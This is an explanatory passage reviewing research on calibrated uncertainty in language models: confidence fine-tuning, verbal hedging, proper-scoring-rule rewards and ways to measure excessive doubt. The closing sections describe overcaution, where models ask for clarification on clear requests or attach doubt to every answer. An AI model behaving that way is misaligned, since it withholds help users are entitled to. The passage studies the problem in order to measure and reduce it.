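A confidence statement gives the user more information than a flag. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) train models to give a numerical confidence with each answer. They sample ten answers per question and find the most common one. If seven of the ten agree, the target confidence is the model's accuracy on questions where seven agree, which might be 40%. They add a little noise to the target and fine-tune the model to give its most common answer with that confidence.

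The table shows results for one GPT-4.1-mini model trained on three subjects and tested on six. AUROC measures how well the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | In training? | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Yes | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics | Yes | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
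| Trivia | Yes | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Medicine | No | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law | No | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | No | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The skill of reporting uncertainty transferred only weakly to new subjects, and calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. Good calibration required converting agreement between a model's answers into accuracy. Models trained to report raw agreement had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.23 to 0.40 on the three training subjects, because they often repeated the same wrong answer.

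Steyvers and colleagues also asked models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on either this comparison task or numerical confidence didn't improve performance on the other. Training on both improved numerical confidence in the new subjects more than training on numerical confidence alone, but Llama 3.1 70B made worse comparisons after joint training than after training on comparisons alone.

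People express doubt more often with words such as "probably" than with numbers. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to do the same, using 200 questions. They sampled the model's answers to each question, sorted its uncertainty into five levels and had stronger models write 40 sentences per question that expressed the matching level. A small model converted the hedges in test answers into numbers.

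| Version of Qwen3 8B | SimpleQA, ECE | SimpleQA, AUROC | NQ-Open, ECE | NQ-Open, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Prompt that says to hedge when unsure | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

Fine-tuning on questions from SimpleQA helped much more on NQ-Open than on SimpleQA itself, where the prompt alone did better. Readers also interpret hedges differently. Tao and colleagues note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70% confidence.

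### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the reward encourages guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead has the model state its confidence and adds a proper scoring rule to the reward. A common choice is

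reward = c − (p − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated confidence. If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2qp − p². This is highest when p = q, where it equals q².

| True chance | Reward for stating 10% | Reward for stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.63 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.81 |

Because q² rises with q, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging the reward over hypothetical users with different tolerances for risk.

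Not every proper scoring rule can replace the squared term. With a logarithmic rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the guarantee of both accuracy and calibration holds only for a particular class of rules. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) can use a logarithmic reward because it scores the model's confidence in an answer it has already generated.

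Scoring rules also work in fine-tuning. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a squared-error score to the probabilities of the tokens that express confidence. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token closest to the answer's true chance of being right. The developer therefore needs to know only whether each answer was correct. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the reward to confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer.

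All these rewards require someone to mark the answer right or wrong. They can discourage a guess about the village station, but they don't help with naming a cat or giving breakup advice.

### When doubt becomes a habit

A stored phrase such as "Your question is ambiguous" is a one-hot target like any other, so a model can learn to produce it without learning when it applies. Half of APA's training examples are requests for clarification, so a model that couldn't tell ambiguous questions from clear ones would learn to ask for clarification half the time. If only 10% of real requests were unclear, 45% of all its responses would be unnecessary requests for clarification.

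Researchers test whether a model expresses too much doubt by including cases where doubt is wrong. Kim and colleagues count the clear questions that a model used to answer correctly but now asks the user to clarify. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* subtracts the rate at which a model asks about clear queries from the rate at which it asks about ambiguous ones, so a model that always asks scores zero. Wu and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which gives 50% to a model that flags every claim as uncertain. This check is useful because some UNIT-ref training responses end with a fixed sentence that expresses either general confidence or general doubt.

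Numerical confidence can also become a habit. A model that is right 40% of the time and always gives 40% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its right and wrong answers get the same confidence. Before fine-tuning, the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested mostly gave confidences of 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95. The noise added to the training targets increased the number of distinct values on trivia questions from 12 to 81 but didn't measurably improve ECE or AUROC. A wider range of numbers is therefore poor evidence that a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

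Developers could expand these tests with clear requests that have many good answers, such as a request to name a cat. A model that asks for clarification before suggesting a name, or gives each name a confidence score, has learned to express doubt where it isn't useful.
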